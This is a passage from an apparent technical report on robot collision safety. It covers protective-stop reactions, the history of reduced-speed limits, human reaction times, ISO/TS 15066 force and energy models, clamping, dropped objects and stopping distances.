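A soft controller can fail without any visible error in its motion. In one test in *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), a controller had to reproduce both the motion of a rod and its contact force. At the lowest stiffness, the force was off by 37 N. At six times that stiffness, the force error fell to about 1 N, but the error in the rod's angle stayed between 9 and 13 degrees, so the missing force could not have been detected from a log of positions.

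Limiting grip force can cause drops. Two fingers hold an object by friction, so twice the grip force times the friction coefficient has to exceed the object's weight plus the force needed to accelerate it. With a 10 N grip and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the gripper can hold about 1.0 kg at rest, but only 0.68 kg while the arm accelerates upwards at 5 m/s². An object held securely in a slow trial can therefore fall at full speed with the same force limit.

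The robot's behaviour after a stall can do damage too. During Rah and Oh's development work, a timeout once switched the simulated arm to stiff position control, which crushed a jammed gear with 213 N of force. They now allow that mode only when the contact force is below 0.5 N.

### What the robot does after detecting a collision

A protective stop is one of several ways to react to a collision. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich compared nine of them in *IROS 2022 Experiment Description*. A Panda arm, the model that Luo and colleagues and Noseworthy and colleagues also used, ran into a measuring device at speeds from 0.04 to 0.25 m/s. Springs and rubber pads gave the device roughly the stiffness of an abdomen, a calf or a forehead. The arm reacted when the external force estimated from its own sensors exceeded 10 N, or when the estimated torque exceeded a set level. The researchers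 ran each combination ten times.

The table gives averages for six of the reactions at 0.25 m/s on the forehead setting.

| Reaction | Peak force | Mean force after 0.5 s | Top speed after contact | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold position | 150 N | 49 N | 0 m/s | 3 mm |
| Stop, then retreat after 0.1 s | 139 N | 0.2 N | 0.14 m/s | 39 mm |
| Go limp (motors only cancel gravity) | 144 N | 1.1 N | 0.08 m/s | 14 mm |
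| Go limp, with reduced apparent inertia | 150 N | 0.1 N | 0.29 m/s | 74 mm |
| Yield to the measured force | 142 N | 0.1 N | 0.69 m/s | 67 mm |
| Retreat along the direction of the force | 143 N | 0.1 N | 0.20 m/s | 55 mm |

All nine reactions had peak forces between 139 and 150 N, about fourteen times the trigger force, so the choice of reaction made almost no difference to the first impact. At 0.15 m/s the peaks varied more, from 74 to 97 N, but probably because of differences between test sessions. Stopping and holding gave 96 N while stopping then retreating gave 76 N, even though the two are identical for the first 0.1 seconds. With most of the other reactions, the whole contact lasted less than 0.05 seconds. The three lowest peaks also came from the three reactions that the researchers designed and tested after seeing the results for the other six.

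The force that remained after the impact did depend on how the robot reacted. A robot that stopped and held its position kept the surface compressed, still pressing with about 50 N on all three surfaces. With every other reaction, the force fell to about 1 N or less. A person can step back from a 50 N push unless they are trapped, for example with a hand pinned against a table. Zanella and colleagues note that the standard's limits for contacts shorter than half a second are at least twice those for sustained contact, so a robot that holds its position becomes subject to the stricter limits.

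The remaining force also grew with speed. On the forehead setting, stopping and holding left 1.4 N at 0.04 m/s, 8 N at 0.08, 22 N at 0.15 and 49 N at 0.25. A team that tested this reaction only at the lowest speed would conclude that the stopped robot exerts almost no force.

An arm that yielded to the measured force recoiled at up to 0.76 m/s, three times its approach speed, and could hit someone standing behind it. Going limp looks like the best compromise in these tests, since the arm moved away slowly and by no more than about 30 mm after approaching at 0.25 m/s. None of the tests included an object in the gripper, however, and a limp arm holding a heavy tool may behave quite differently.

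The arm's own force readings were too low, and the error increased with speed. In stop-and-hold trials on the forehead setting, the arm recorded a peak of 13 N at 0.04 m/s and 71 N at 0.25 m/s, while the measuring device recorded 18 N and 150 N. A correction factor from slow trials would therefore be wrong for faster ones. Noseworthy and colleagues also measured force with this arm model's joint sensors, so their peaks may be too low, though probably by less because their robot made gentle contact.

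### What a stop leaves out of the record

In the Munich measurements, the first blow went far past the 10 N trigger, and the measuring device recorded all of it. The protective stop removed the push that would have followed if the robot had carried on with its task. A log that keeps recording through the stop therefore contains the true impact peak for that speed, but only a lower bound on the pressing force. If the log notes only that the force passed 10 N, it gives a lower bound on both, and the true peak can be up to 15 times that bound.

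Stops also end runs that would have succeeded. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a tilted hole under force limits of 6.5 to 9 N. The simulation didn't stop the arm when it exceeded its limit. The arm completed 96.5% of insertions, but only 85.8% without exceeding the limit. A protective stop at the limit would have halted about one in nine of the completed insertions. With a fixed-stiffness controller, it would have halted more than a quarter.

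Before training, He and Deng ran 21 trials at each of three controller gains to choose the range of force limits. From the lowest gain to the highest, the 95th percentile of peak force rose by 1.3 N, while the median hardly changed. With so few trials, the 95th percentile is close to the single hardest contact, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that a change can raise the highest forces without noticeably affecting typical ones. An automatic stop set between the median and the 95th percentile would prevent the test from recording the forces that changed.

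An early stop also hides failures that would have come later in the same run. Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times, the force stop ends 40 attempts during the grasp, and the robot drops the object in 6 of the remaining 60. The drop rate is 6% of all attempts but 10% of those that got past the grasp. Without the stop, the rate may be higher than 10%, because the 40 halted attempts probably included the worst grasps. To correct for this, evaluators need to record the phase in which each stop occurred and estimate how the halted attempts would have continued.

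Published trials seldom include that much detail. Noseworthy and colleagues are unusual in reporting both the force limits and the measured forces for runs on a real robot. Luo and colleagues explain their clip carefully, but they report only success rates and times, with 100 successes in 100 trials on each task. Readers can't tell from these results how often the clip prevented a hard push.

Benchmarks usually sort failures by what went wrong with the task. *Spa-Bench* (2026) includes categories for failed grasps, drops and timeouts, and *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) includes unstable grasps and repetitive loops. A gripper that stalls at its force limit could fall under several of these. In *PEAfowl* (2026), a trial fails if the robot needs manual correction, someone has to restore the scene, or two minutes run out. Under those rules, a harmless stop that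 someone has to clear and a crushed object that someone has to replace each count as one failure.

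## How speed and cages change the chance that a robot hits a person

The second factor in the harm-rate formula is the chance that a failure reaches a person. For this to happen, someone has to be in the robot's path and not get away or stop the robot in time. A cage keeps people out of the path. A speed cap gives them more time to react, but it can also affect how close they are willing to stand.

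### What a fenced trial can measure

When nobody is within the robot's reach, the measured injury rate is always zero. A policy that often swings its arm wildly gets the same result as one that never fails, because the formula multiplies both failure rates by a contact probability of zero. Running the trial for longer doesn't help, because the result still applies only to a cell that people stay out of. For such a cell, 1,000 hours without an injury puts the rate below about 3 injuries per 1,000 hours, using the usual 95% bound.

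People do go into fenced cells. In *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, Beauchamp and Stobbe conclude that accidents are most likely during programming and maintenance, when someone is within the robot's reach. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, describes a worker's death in a cell with a safety rail and an interlocked gate. The back end of the robot trapped the worker against a steel pole outside the arm's working zone.

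In a fenced trial, an engineer can still mark the space that people will later occupy and log how often, how far and how fast the arm enters it. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) uses a rule of this kind for simulated arms. An episode counts as unsafe if more than 5% of the robot's hand, or more than 1% of its body, extends outside a permitted region. It also counts as unsafe if an object moves faster than 1 m/s, which would catch some thrown objects that a record of the arm's position would miss.

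Near misses are useful too, because they are more common than collisions. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) measures the smallest gap between a simulated arm and an obstacle in each run and reports how often it fell below 2 cm and below 5 cm. In a real cell, a post or a dummy could serve as the obstacle. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) places a simulated person or hand in the policy's workspace, but a stationary hand doesn't flinch or reach for the same object as the robot.

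In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), as in SafeManip, policies with high success rates still often broke safety rules. The 15 policies that succeeded in over 90% of tabletop tasks broke a rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. The rules cover problems such as excessive contact and disturbed objects, so these percentages don't measure how often a robot touches a person.

To estimate contacts from excursions, an engineer also needs to know when people will be there. Suppose an arm reaches into the spot where an operator will later stand 4 times in 100 hours, and the operator will be there a tenth of the time. If the excursions and the operator's presence are independent, they will coincide about once every 250 hours. They probably aren't independent, since events such as jams bring the operator over to the robot. If the policy learned from images of an empty cell, it may also behave differently when a person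 appears in its camera images.

### Where the 250 mm/s limit came from

The reduced-speed limit in today's standards goes back at least to 1986, when the Robotic Industries Association published a US standard requiring every robot to have a slow speed of at most 10 inches (25 cm) per second. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reports that ISO had endorsed the same figure. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety regulator, cited it as the limit for programming sessions, in which a trained operator steers the arm through its task with a handheld control called a teach pendant.

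Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, described 250 mm/s as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. A Yamaha controller manual makes the stronger claim that operators can "easily avoid" a robot that stays within the speed limit. The controller's service mode keeps the robot below 3% of its maximum speed. If 3% corresponds to 250 mm/s, the robot's top speed is around 8 m/s.

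There was little evidence for the number. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, called it "clearly arbitrary". According to the longer report by Helander and Karwan, members of a US robot standards committee and of the US group advising ISO also recognised this. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, had drafted a limit of 6 inches (15 cm) per second based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s, apparently the only one of the three limits based on an experiment.

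In that experiment, which Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984, 11 people pressed a button to make a robot rise, and the robot moved towards them instead. On average, they took 0.53 seconds to release the button, which stopped the robot. Adding two standard deviations to allow for slow reactions gives 1.42 seconds, and an arm moving at 14 cm/s covers 19.8 cm in that time. The guidance assumed a programmer's face would be 20 to 30 cm from the arm, close enough to see the work clearly, so an arm moving at 14 cm/s would stop just short of it. At 25 cm/s, the arm would cover 35.5 cm and hit the face.

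The slow reactions determine this limit, since an average person would have stopped the arm within about 13 cm even at 25 cm/s. They are also the least certain part of the calculation. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, so large compared with the mean that a few people must have been very slow. With 11 subjects and such a skewed distribution, more than a few people may take longer than 1.42 seconds to react.

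Two later studies also arrived at lower limits. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot*, tested five students and four industrial workers and fitted a regression model to the distance the robot moved before they responded. For the same assumed viewing distance of 20 to 30 cm, the study recommended a maximum of 17 cm/s near robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the operator lets go. Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm as a Guide*, put the safe speed between 10 and 20 cm/s, based on the distances people chose and how dangerous the robot seemed to them.

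All of these limits concern a programmer who works close to the arm and expects it to move. None of the studies tested whether 25 cm/s is slow enough for a passer-by, or for someone working beside a robot controlled by a learned policy, whose next movement they can't predict.

### How quickly people stop an arm

Helander and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target position and back, and hit an emergency button if it went past the target. In each trial, the arm made 20 to 30 movements and overran the target on three of them, at unpredictable moments.

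At 15 cm/s, the arm travelled an average of 6 cm past the target before it stopped, which corresponds to a reaction time of about 400 ms. At 25 cm/s the overrun was about 7.5 cm (310 ms), and at 45 cm/s it was 10.9 cm (250 ms). Tripling the speed increased the overrun by only about 80% because people reacted sooner to a faster arm. Helander and colleagues think the overruns were easier to see at higher speed.

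This gain can't continue for long as speed rises. The overrun grew linearly with speed and was about 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 seconds. The men may have noticed the fault once the arm was a few centimetres past its target and then taken 0.16 seconds to hit the button. That is already very fast, so they could hardly react faster at higher speeds. Extending the line to 1 m/s gives an overrun of about 20 cm, but 1 m/s is more than twice the highest speed tested.

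### Time to contact

To avoid a blow, a person has to perceive the movement, decide to act and move a hand to the button before the robot arrives. The time available is

time to contact = distance ÷ speed

Helander and colleagues print this fraction upside down, as speed divided by distance. The longer report has the same misprint in one place and the correct version in another.

An arm moving at 0.25 m/s takes 1.2 seconds to reach a person standing still 30 cm away, while an arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.3 seconds. The average person in Sugimoto's experiment would stop the slower arm more than half a second before it reached them, but would still be reacting when the faster one hit them. Even a reaction time of 250 ms, the best average in the American experiment, would leave the controller and brakes only 50 ms to stop the faster arm.

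The table extends this example to other speeds. Its last column uses the mean and standard deviation of reaction times from Sugimoto's experiment and assumes that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. It excludes braking time.

| Arm speed | Time to cover 30 cm | Distance covered in 1.42 s | Share of people who react too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m/s | 2.1 s | 20 cm | 1% |
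| 0.25 m/s | 1.2 s | 36 cm | 7% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 71 cm | 30% |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 142 cm | 66% |

The percentages are rough because they come from 11 subjects and an assumed curve, but they show why the chance of contact doesn't rise in proportion to speed. Quadrupling the speed from 0.25 to 1 m/s multiplies the share of late reactions by more than nine. At 1 m/s that share is already 66%, so doubling the speed again could at most raise it to 100%. An engineer who drew a straight line through contact rates measured at two low speeds would therefore get the wrong rate at full speed.

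The effect can also be weaker than this. In *Tortoise and the Hare Robot*, halving the top speed of a remotely driven robot reduced collisions by 32% and lengthened the navigation task by 10%. Those drivers steered throughout, so they could correct course early instead of waiting for a fault and pressing a button.

A speed cap also protects people much less when they walk into the robot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If a person walks at that speed straight towards an approaching arm from 30 cm away, the two speeds add up, and contact comes in 0.16 seconds with the arm at 0.25 m/s and 0.12 seconds with the arm at 1 m/s. Both times are too short for the person to react. The cap would still make the impact less severe, but by less than the reduction in the arm's own speed suggests.

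### Attentive subjects and surprised bystanders

The reaction experiments understate the danger to a surprised bystander, because the subjects knew what to look for and had a stop button ready. The men in Helander's experiment first practised on two overruns at 25 cm/s, then saw a fault in at least one movement in ten. Helander and Karwan warned that such signals soon stop being unexpected if they come often.

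Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, gave subjects even more preparation. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 learned in advance that the robot often malfunctioned, practised 20 emergency stops and stood behind a plywood barrier, out of the robot's reach. They took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average to move a hand from a touch pad to the stop button, depending on the button's size and position. The timer started only when the hand left the pad, so these times exclude noticing the fault and deciding to act. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s would travel 11 to 17 cm during the hand movement alone.

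A bystander usually has no button to press and has to move their head or body out of the way, which may take longer. They may also be looking elsewhere. In Beauchamp's experiment, the robot moved farther before people responded when they had a more demanding task, when the motion began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was as dim as 10 lux. Above 100 lux, extra light made no difference. The results also suggested that dim light matters more as the robot gets faster, so a slow trial in a well-lit laboratory may underestimate the overrun because of both its speed and its lighting.

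Some people won't react at all when a robot moves unexpectedly, so a reaction time averaged over successful stops leaves them out. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) points out that the main problem may be whether a technician detects the movement, and that a slow robot can still trap someone.

People are likely to miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory to model the decision to press the stop button: an observer presses it only if a movement looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold. If *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, the best threshold is proportional to (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, so the observer should require stronger evidence before stopping the robot when dangerous movements are rarer.

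Suppose that safe and dangerous movements look three standard deviations apart to an observer, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If 12% of movements are dangerous, roughly as in the experiment, an ideal observer misses about 1% of them. If one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, the same observer misses about half. Real people shift their threshold for stopping the robot less than an ideal observer would, so the actual change would be smaller. Pressure to keep a production line moving would make it larger. A supervisor who catches nearly every fault of an unreliable policy in a trial may therefore catch a much smaller share once the policy has improved.

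### How people adjust to a robot's speed

People choose how close to stand to a robot, but estimates of time to contact usually hold that distance fixed. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they considered safe. The median distance was 1.3 cm when the arm moved at 14 cm/s and 19.5 cm when it moved at 46 cm/s. At those distances, the slow arm would have reached them in 0.09 seconds and the fast one in 0.42 seconds. The students would have had less time to react to the slow arm, although it would also have hit them more gently.

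These subjects were students in a laboratory, and Helander and Karwan doubted that experienced robot operators would judge distances the same way. Still, if people stand closer to a slow robot, a capped trial could record more contacts than full-speed use would. People also may not adjust steadily as the robot's speed rises from the cap to full speed. In a study by Karwowski and colleagues, subjects perceived about the same danger at every speed from 20 to 40 cm/s, even though doubling the speed halves the time to contact from a given distance.

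When people are asked to stop an approaching robot, the results depend heavily on the instructions. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, and asked them to press a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The distance at which 20% of people would stop the robot ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending on how it held its arms. Even at 0.88 m, the robot was still 2.2 seconds away from reaching the person. These distances measure comfort, so they are little help in estimating how late someone could stop the robot and still avoid a collision.

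People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when it stretched its arms 45 cm forward than when its arms were down. This didn't fully offset the longer reach, so the robot's hands ended up roughly 9 to 14 cm closer to the person than its torso had been with the arms down. The experiment used a single speed, so it can't show how people would respond to a faster approach.

In the NIOSH experiment reported in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025) varied the speed of a virtual robot arm. Across a table from the arm, 56 people picked up blue objects while it picked up red ones, in a layout that forced their paths to cross. As the arm's speed rose from 60 to 180 degrees per second, average ratings of surprise rose from 1.19 to 1.65 and fear from 1.18 to 1.67, on a scale from 1 to 6. Even the slowest setting was above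 the speed limit in the robot standards.

Participants' hand speed didn't change significantly with the robot's speed. It averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 m/s for the three sizes of arm, so if a robot approached at 0.25 m/s, a hand reaching towards it would contribute more than two thirds of the closing speed. Participants moved their hands faster and reported less fear as the 27 trials went on. If real workers behave the same way, they won't move more cautiously around a faster robot, and the chance of contact will rise with speed.

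But the participants knew the virtual arm couldn't hit them, and the experiment didn't record collisions. Results may also differ for robots that move around. In *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026), people did a loading task with a wheeled robot, and the robot's speed and path had the largest effect on measures that included how people positioned themselves around it.

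*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) points out that a robot can startle someone into a rapid involuntary movement even when its own motion counts as biomechanically safe. That movement could put a hand or head in the robot's path. At very short range, a speed cap may not prevent contact, because the person could hit the robot however slowly it is moving.

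## How contact force and energy grow with speed

To estimate the force when a robot hits someone, engineers usually use a model from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification behind the contact limits in ISO 10218-2. The model covers only blunt impacts to which the robot's motors add nothing. For those impacts, it gives force as a simple function of speed, which engineers could use to scale up a measurement from a slow impact.

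### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the collision as motion along a line. One mass, m_R, represents the robot, and another, m_H, represents the body part it hits. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the flesh that the impact compresses.

Both are effective masses, the mass that each side presents at the point of contact. For the body, this includes whatever has to move along with the struck part. Zanella and colleagues explain that the specification gives a forearm 2 kg, although an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg can't pull it back freely.

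Zanella and colleagues also derive the force step by step. The robot arrives at speed *v* relative to the body, and the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so at that moment

shared speed = m_R × *v* ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The robot started with kinetic energy ½ m_R *v*². Subtracting the kinetic energy of both masses at the shared speed leaves the energy in the spring:

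energy = ½ μ *v*², where μ = m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² ÷ 2*k*, and equating the two energies gives the peak force:

*F* = *v* × √(μ*k*)

Doubling the speed therefore doubles the force and quadruples the energy. In the Munich collision tests, peak force on the forehead setting rose roughly in proportion to speed, increasing 8.3-fold when the speed rose 6.25-fold.

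Researchers disagree somewhat about how cautious the formula is. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call it highly conservative because the specification assumes that robot and body don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that this assumption makes no difference, because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any bounce. They are right within the model, since energy lost before the peak could matter but an ideal spring loses none.

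### A blow to the chest

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits someone in the chest. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, so the reduced mass μ is 8 kg and √(μ*k*) is 447 N per m/s. At 0.25 m/s, the peak force is 112 N and the spring absorbs 0.25 J. At 1 m/s, the peak force is 447 N and the spring absorbs 4 J.

The limit for a chest that is free to recoil is 280 N, which this robot would reach at about 0.63 m/s. A trial at 0.25 m/s would produce 40% of that force, but the same impact at 1 m/s would exceed the limit by 60%.

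In the model, the force peaks 28 milliseconds after contact at any speed, because a faster robot compresses the chest further in the same time. A protective stop that needs 100 milliseconds to take effect is therefore too late to reduce the first impact.

The next table applies the same 10 kg robot to other parts of the body. The masses, stiffnesses and basic force limits come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The force limits and stiffnesses match those in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. The force limit for free impacts is twice the basic limit everywhere except the head and face.

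| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Free-impact limit | Force at 0.25 m/s | Force at 1 m/s | Speed that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | 120 N | 479 N | 0.14 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 4.4 kg | 150 N/mm | 130 N | 169 N | 677 N | 0.19 m/s |
| Lower leg | 75 kg | 60 N/mm | 260 N | 182 N | 728 N | 0.36 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 112 N | 447 N | 0.63 m/s |
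| Upper arm | 3 kg | 30 N/mm | 300 N | 66 N | 263 N | 1.14 m/s |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 52 N | 206 N | 1.36 m/s |

Even at the reduced-speed limit of 250 mm/s, this robot would hit a face with nearly twice the permitted force. DGUV tells designers to arrange the workspace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

These limits will probably change. ISO wrote in the specification that it expected the values to evolve, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor on biomechanical thresholds, which ISO began in June 2025. New limits would change the speeds in the last column but not how force grows with speed.

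The *v* in the formula is the closing speed, which includes the person's own movement. If someone leans towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s closes at 0.75 m/s and hits the chest with 335 N, while an arm moving at 1 m/s closes at 1.5 m/s and hits it with 671 N. Quadrupling the arm's speed only doubles the force, but even the slower arm exceeds the limit.

### Posture and payload

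A robot's effective mass, taken as 10 kg in the example, is hard to determine. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of the payload. For a Panda arm with nothing in its gripper, this gives about 5.5 kg.

The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For a blow in direction *u*, it is

effective mass = 1 ÷ (*u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*)

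Here the matrix *M* describes the arm's inertia about its joints, and the matrix *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm moves. The effective mass is low where a push easily turns the joints, and very high when someone pushes a nearly straight arm along its length, because that push barely turns them.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, calculated an effective mass of 2.9 kg for a Panda arm in their test set-up, about half the specification's estimate. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the same arm across its workspace. For a blow to the back of a person who is free to move, the limit averaged 1.77 m/s with the posture-dependent mass and 57% of that with the specification's fixed mass. The fixed mass is conservative on average, but in some postures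 it is too low and allows speeds at which the contact force exceeds the limit.

Posture can therefore change the force while the speed stays the same. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used 0.5 m/s in its collision tests because the formula predicted forces above 280 N in only some of the robot's configurations. Measurements in a lecture by Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, differ by 100% between places where the specification predicts the same force. An engineer who extrapolates from a slow impact has to check that the arm would be in the same posture at full speed. Logging the joint angles during a capped trial can help, because the engineer can then calculate the effective mass along the whole path without the robot hitting anything.

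The effect of payload depends on what the robot hits. A 3 kg workpiece raises the Panda's effective mass from 5.5 to 8.5 kg. At the same speed, this adds about 20% to the force on a chest but only 2% to the force on a free hand, which is so light that it gets knocked aside. If the hand is trapped against a table, the increase is 24%. DGUV considers heavy workpieces unsuitable for work without a fence because their inertia usually pushes the contact over the limits.

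Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using the controller to lower the arm's effective mass, so that it responds to a push as if it were lighter. The formula then allows higher speeds. They tested this in simulation. In the Munich tests, switching to a lower apparent inertia after the collision didn't reduce the first peak. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's controller is active before contact, so it might do better, but the motors would still have to respond within a few hundredths of a second.

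### When the robot traps someone

A person with their back to a wall can't recoil, so m_H in the formula becomes infinite and μ becomes the robot's full effective mass. At 0.25 m/s, this raises the force on the chest only from 112 to 125 N, because the chest's effective mass is much larger than the robot's. The force on a hand rises from 52 to 217 N.

The specification distinguishes clamping, which it calls quasi-static contact, from free impact, which it calls transient contact, and limits clamping force to 140 N for both the chest and the hand. Kirschner and colleagues point out that its definitions confuse whether the body part can move with how long the force lasts. When a robot traps a hand and immediately backs off, the contact fits neither definition properly. Their four robots were allowed to move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s when that contact was treated as a free impact, but only at 0.28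 to 0.40 m/s when the hand was treated as immovable.

Even the lower speeds were too high at some positions. The formula predicted 280 N, but the robots hit a fixed measuring device with 289 to 427 N at one position and 228 to 292 N at a second position, 10 to 20 cm farther from the base. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that a usable model of trapped contact would also need to include the robot's contact sensitivity and braking distance, because the arm keeps driving until it detects the collision.

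The derivation leaves this out, since it counts only the energy the robot brings to the contact. If the motors keep pushing a trapped body part with a constant force *P*, they add *P* times the compression, and the same energy balance gives

peak force = *P* + √(*P*² + m_R × *k* × *v*²)

The table uses the 10 kg robot again, with a chest against a wall and a motor force of 100 N.

| Speed | Peak force, motors off | Peak force, motors pushing | Force that remains |
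|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 25 N | 203 N | 100 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 125 N | 260 N | 100 N |
| 1 m/s | 500 N | 610 N | 100 N |

At low speed, nearly all of the peak force comes from the motors, so scaling it in proportion to speed gives the wrong answer. Someone who measured 203 N at 0.05 m/s would predict about 4,060 N at 1 m/s, which is more than six times too high. The sustained force after impact doesn't scale with speed either, because it depends on the motors, the torque limits and the controller. If a team raises the force limit when it removes the speed cap, the sustained force can rise even for an arm that is moving slowly at contact.

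Approach speed can still have an indirect effect, as it did in the Munich tests, probably because a faster arm sinks in farther before it stops. DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

### Sharp edges and stiffening tissue

The force limits assume a blunt contact. With an edge or a corner, the pressure matters more:

pressure = force ÷ contact area

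The specification allows pressures at the breastbone of 120 N/cm² for clamping and 240 N/cm² for a free impact. The 112 N blow at 0.25 m/s stays under the free-impact limit if it spreads over at least half a square centimetre. If it lands through the edge of a metal bracket 2 mm wide and 10 mm long, the pressure is 560 N/cm², more than twice the limit. A robot has to meet both the force and pressure limits, so this one fails at reduced speed even though its force is acceptable.

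A narrow edge also lowers the stiffness, because it sinks in more easily than a flat plate. Once it cuts the skin, the spring model no longer applies. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gives the example of a robot that is too weak to be dangerous in itself but still needs a guard if it handles a knife.

Flesh also stiffens as it compresses. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from DGUV's research institute IFA, replaces the single spring with a force-compression curve made of two slopes that meet at a transition point, and adds up the energy along that curve. It covers 24 places on the body.

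Suppose a chest has a stiffness of 15 N/mm for the first 8 mm of compression and 50 N/mm beyond that. With the same reduced mass of 8 kg, a blow at 0.25 m/s stays within the first 8 mm and peaks at 87 N. A blow at 1 m/s compresses the chest into the stiffer range and peaks at 605 N, so quadrupling the speed multiplies the force by seven instead of four. The energy grows sixteenfold whatever the stiffness, which makes it the safer quantity to scale when the tissue's stiffness at the higher speed is unknown. An engineer then needs a force-compression curve for that part of the body to convert the energy back into force.

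Many robots also have a higher effective mass when they hit something soft, according to IFA, which recommends measuring with at least one hard and one soft device.

### Dropped objects and falling robots

Once an object leaves the gripper, no speed cap, force limit or protective stop can affect it. A 1 kg part that falls 1 m gains 9.8 J, more than twice the energy that the chest absorbed from the arm at 1 m/s. If the arm was moving horizontally at 0.25 m/s when it let go, its motion adds 0.03 J. At 1 m/s it adds 0.5 J, only about 5% of the energy from the fall.

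The arm's speed mainly affects where a dropped object lands. During a 1 m fall, the object travels 11 cm sideways if the arm was moving at 0.25 m/s, 45 cm at 1 m/s and 1.4 m at 3 m/s. An object that lands beside the table in a capped trial could hit someone's foot when the arm runs at full speed. A thrown object, like the can in the simulated bin task, goes farther still if the arm was moving upwards. Dropped objects can also lead to a second accident because people reach in to pick them up. DGUV lists this reaching in among the situations designers should expect.

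A falling robot also gets its energy from its height. A 60 kg humanoid 1.7 m tall that tips over like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet loses 500 J of potential energy, and its head hits the floor at 7 m/s. When it has tipped by 45 degrees, its head is moving at 3.8 m/s and is 1.2 m from its feet horizontally and 1.2 m above the floor, roughly level with a bystander's chest.

The chest formula gives about 2,200 N for that blow, nearly eight times the limit. The exact figure is unreliable because it implies that the chest compresses by 9 cm, far more than a simple spring can represent. A real humanoid would also bend at the knees or put out an arm. But limiting its arms to 250 mm/s would not change the energy of the fall.

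An industrial arm may also sag or drop under gravity when its motors lose power. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires the arm to hold a safe position in a power failure and explicitly addresses the hazards of gravity and stored energy.

### Stopping distance

Speed also determines how far a robot travels after something triggers a stop. It first keeps going while the sensors and controller respond, then slows down. With a response time *t* and a constant deceleration *a*,

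stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

The distance a robot travels before it starts braking grows in proportion to its speed, and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The following figures assume a response time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 2.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 3.1 cm |
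| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 2 m/s | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |

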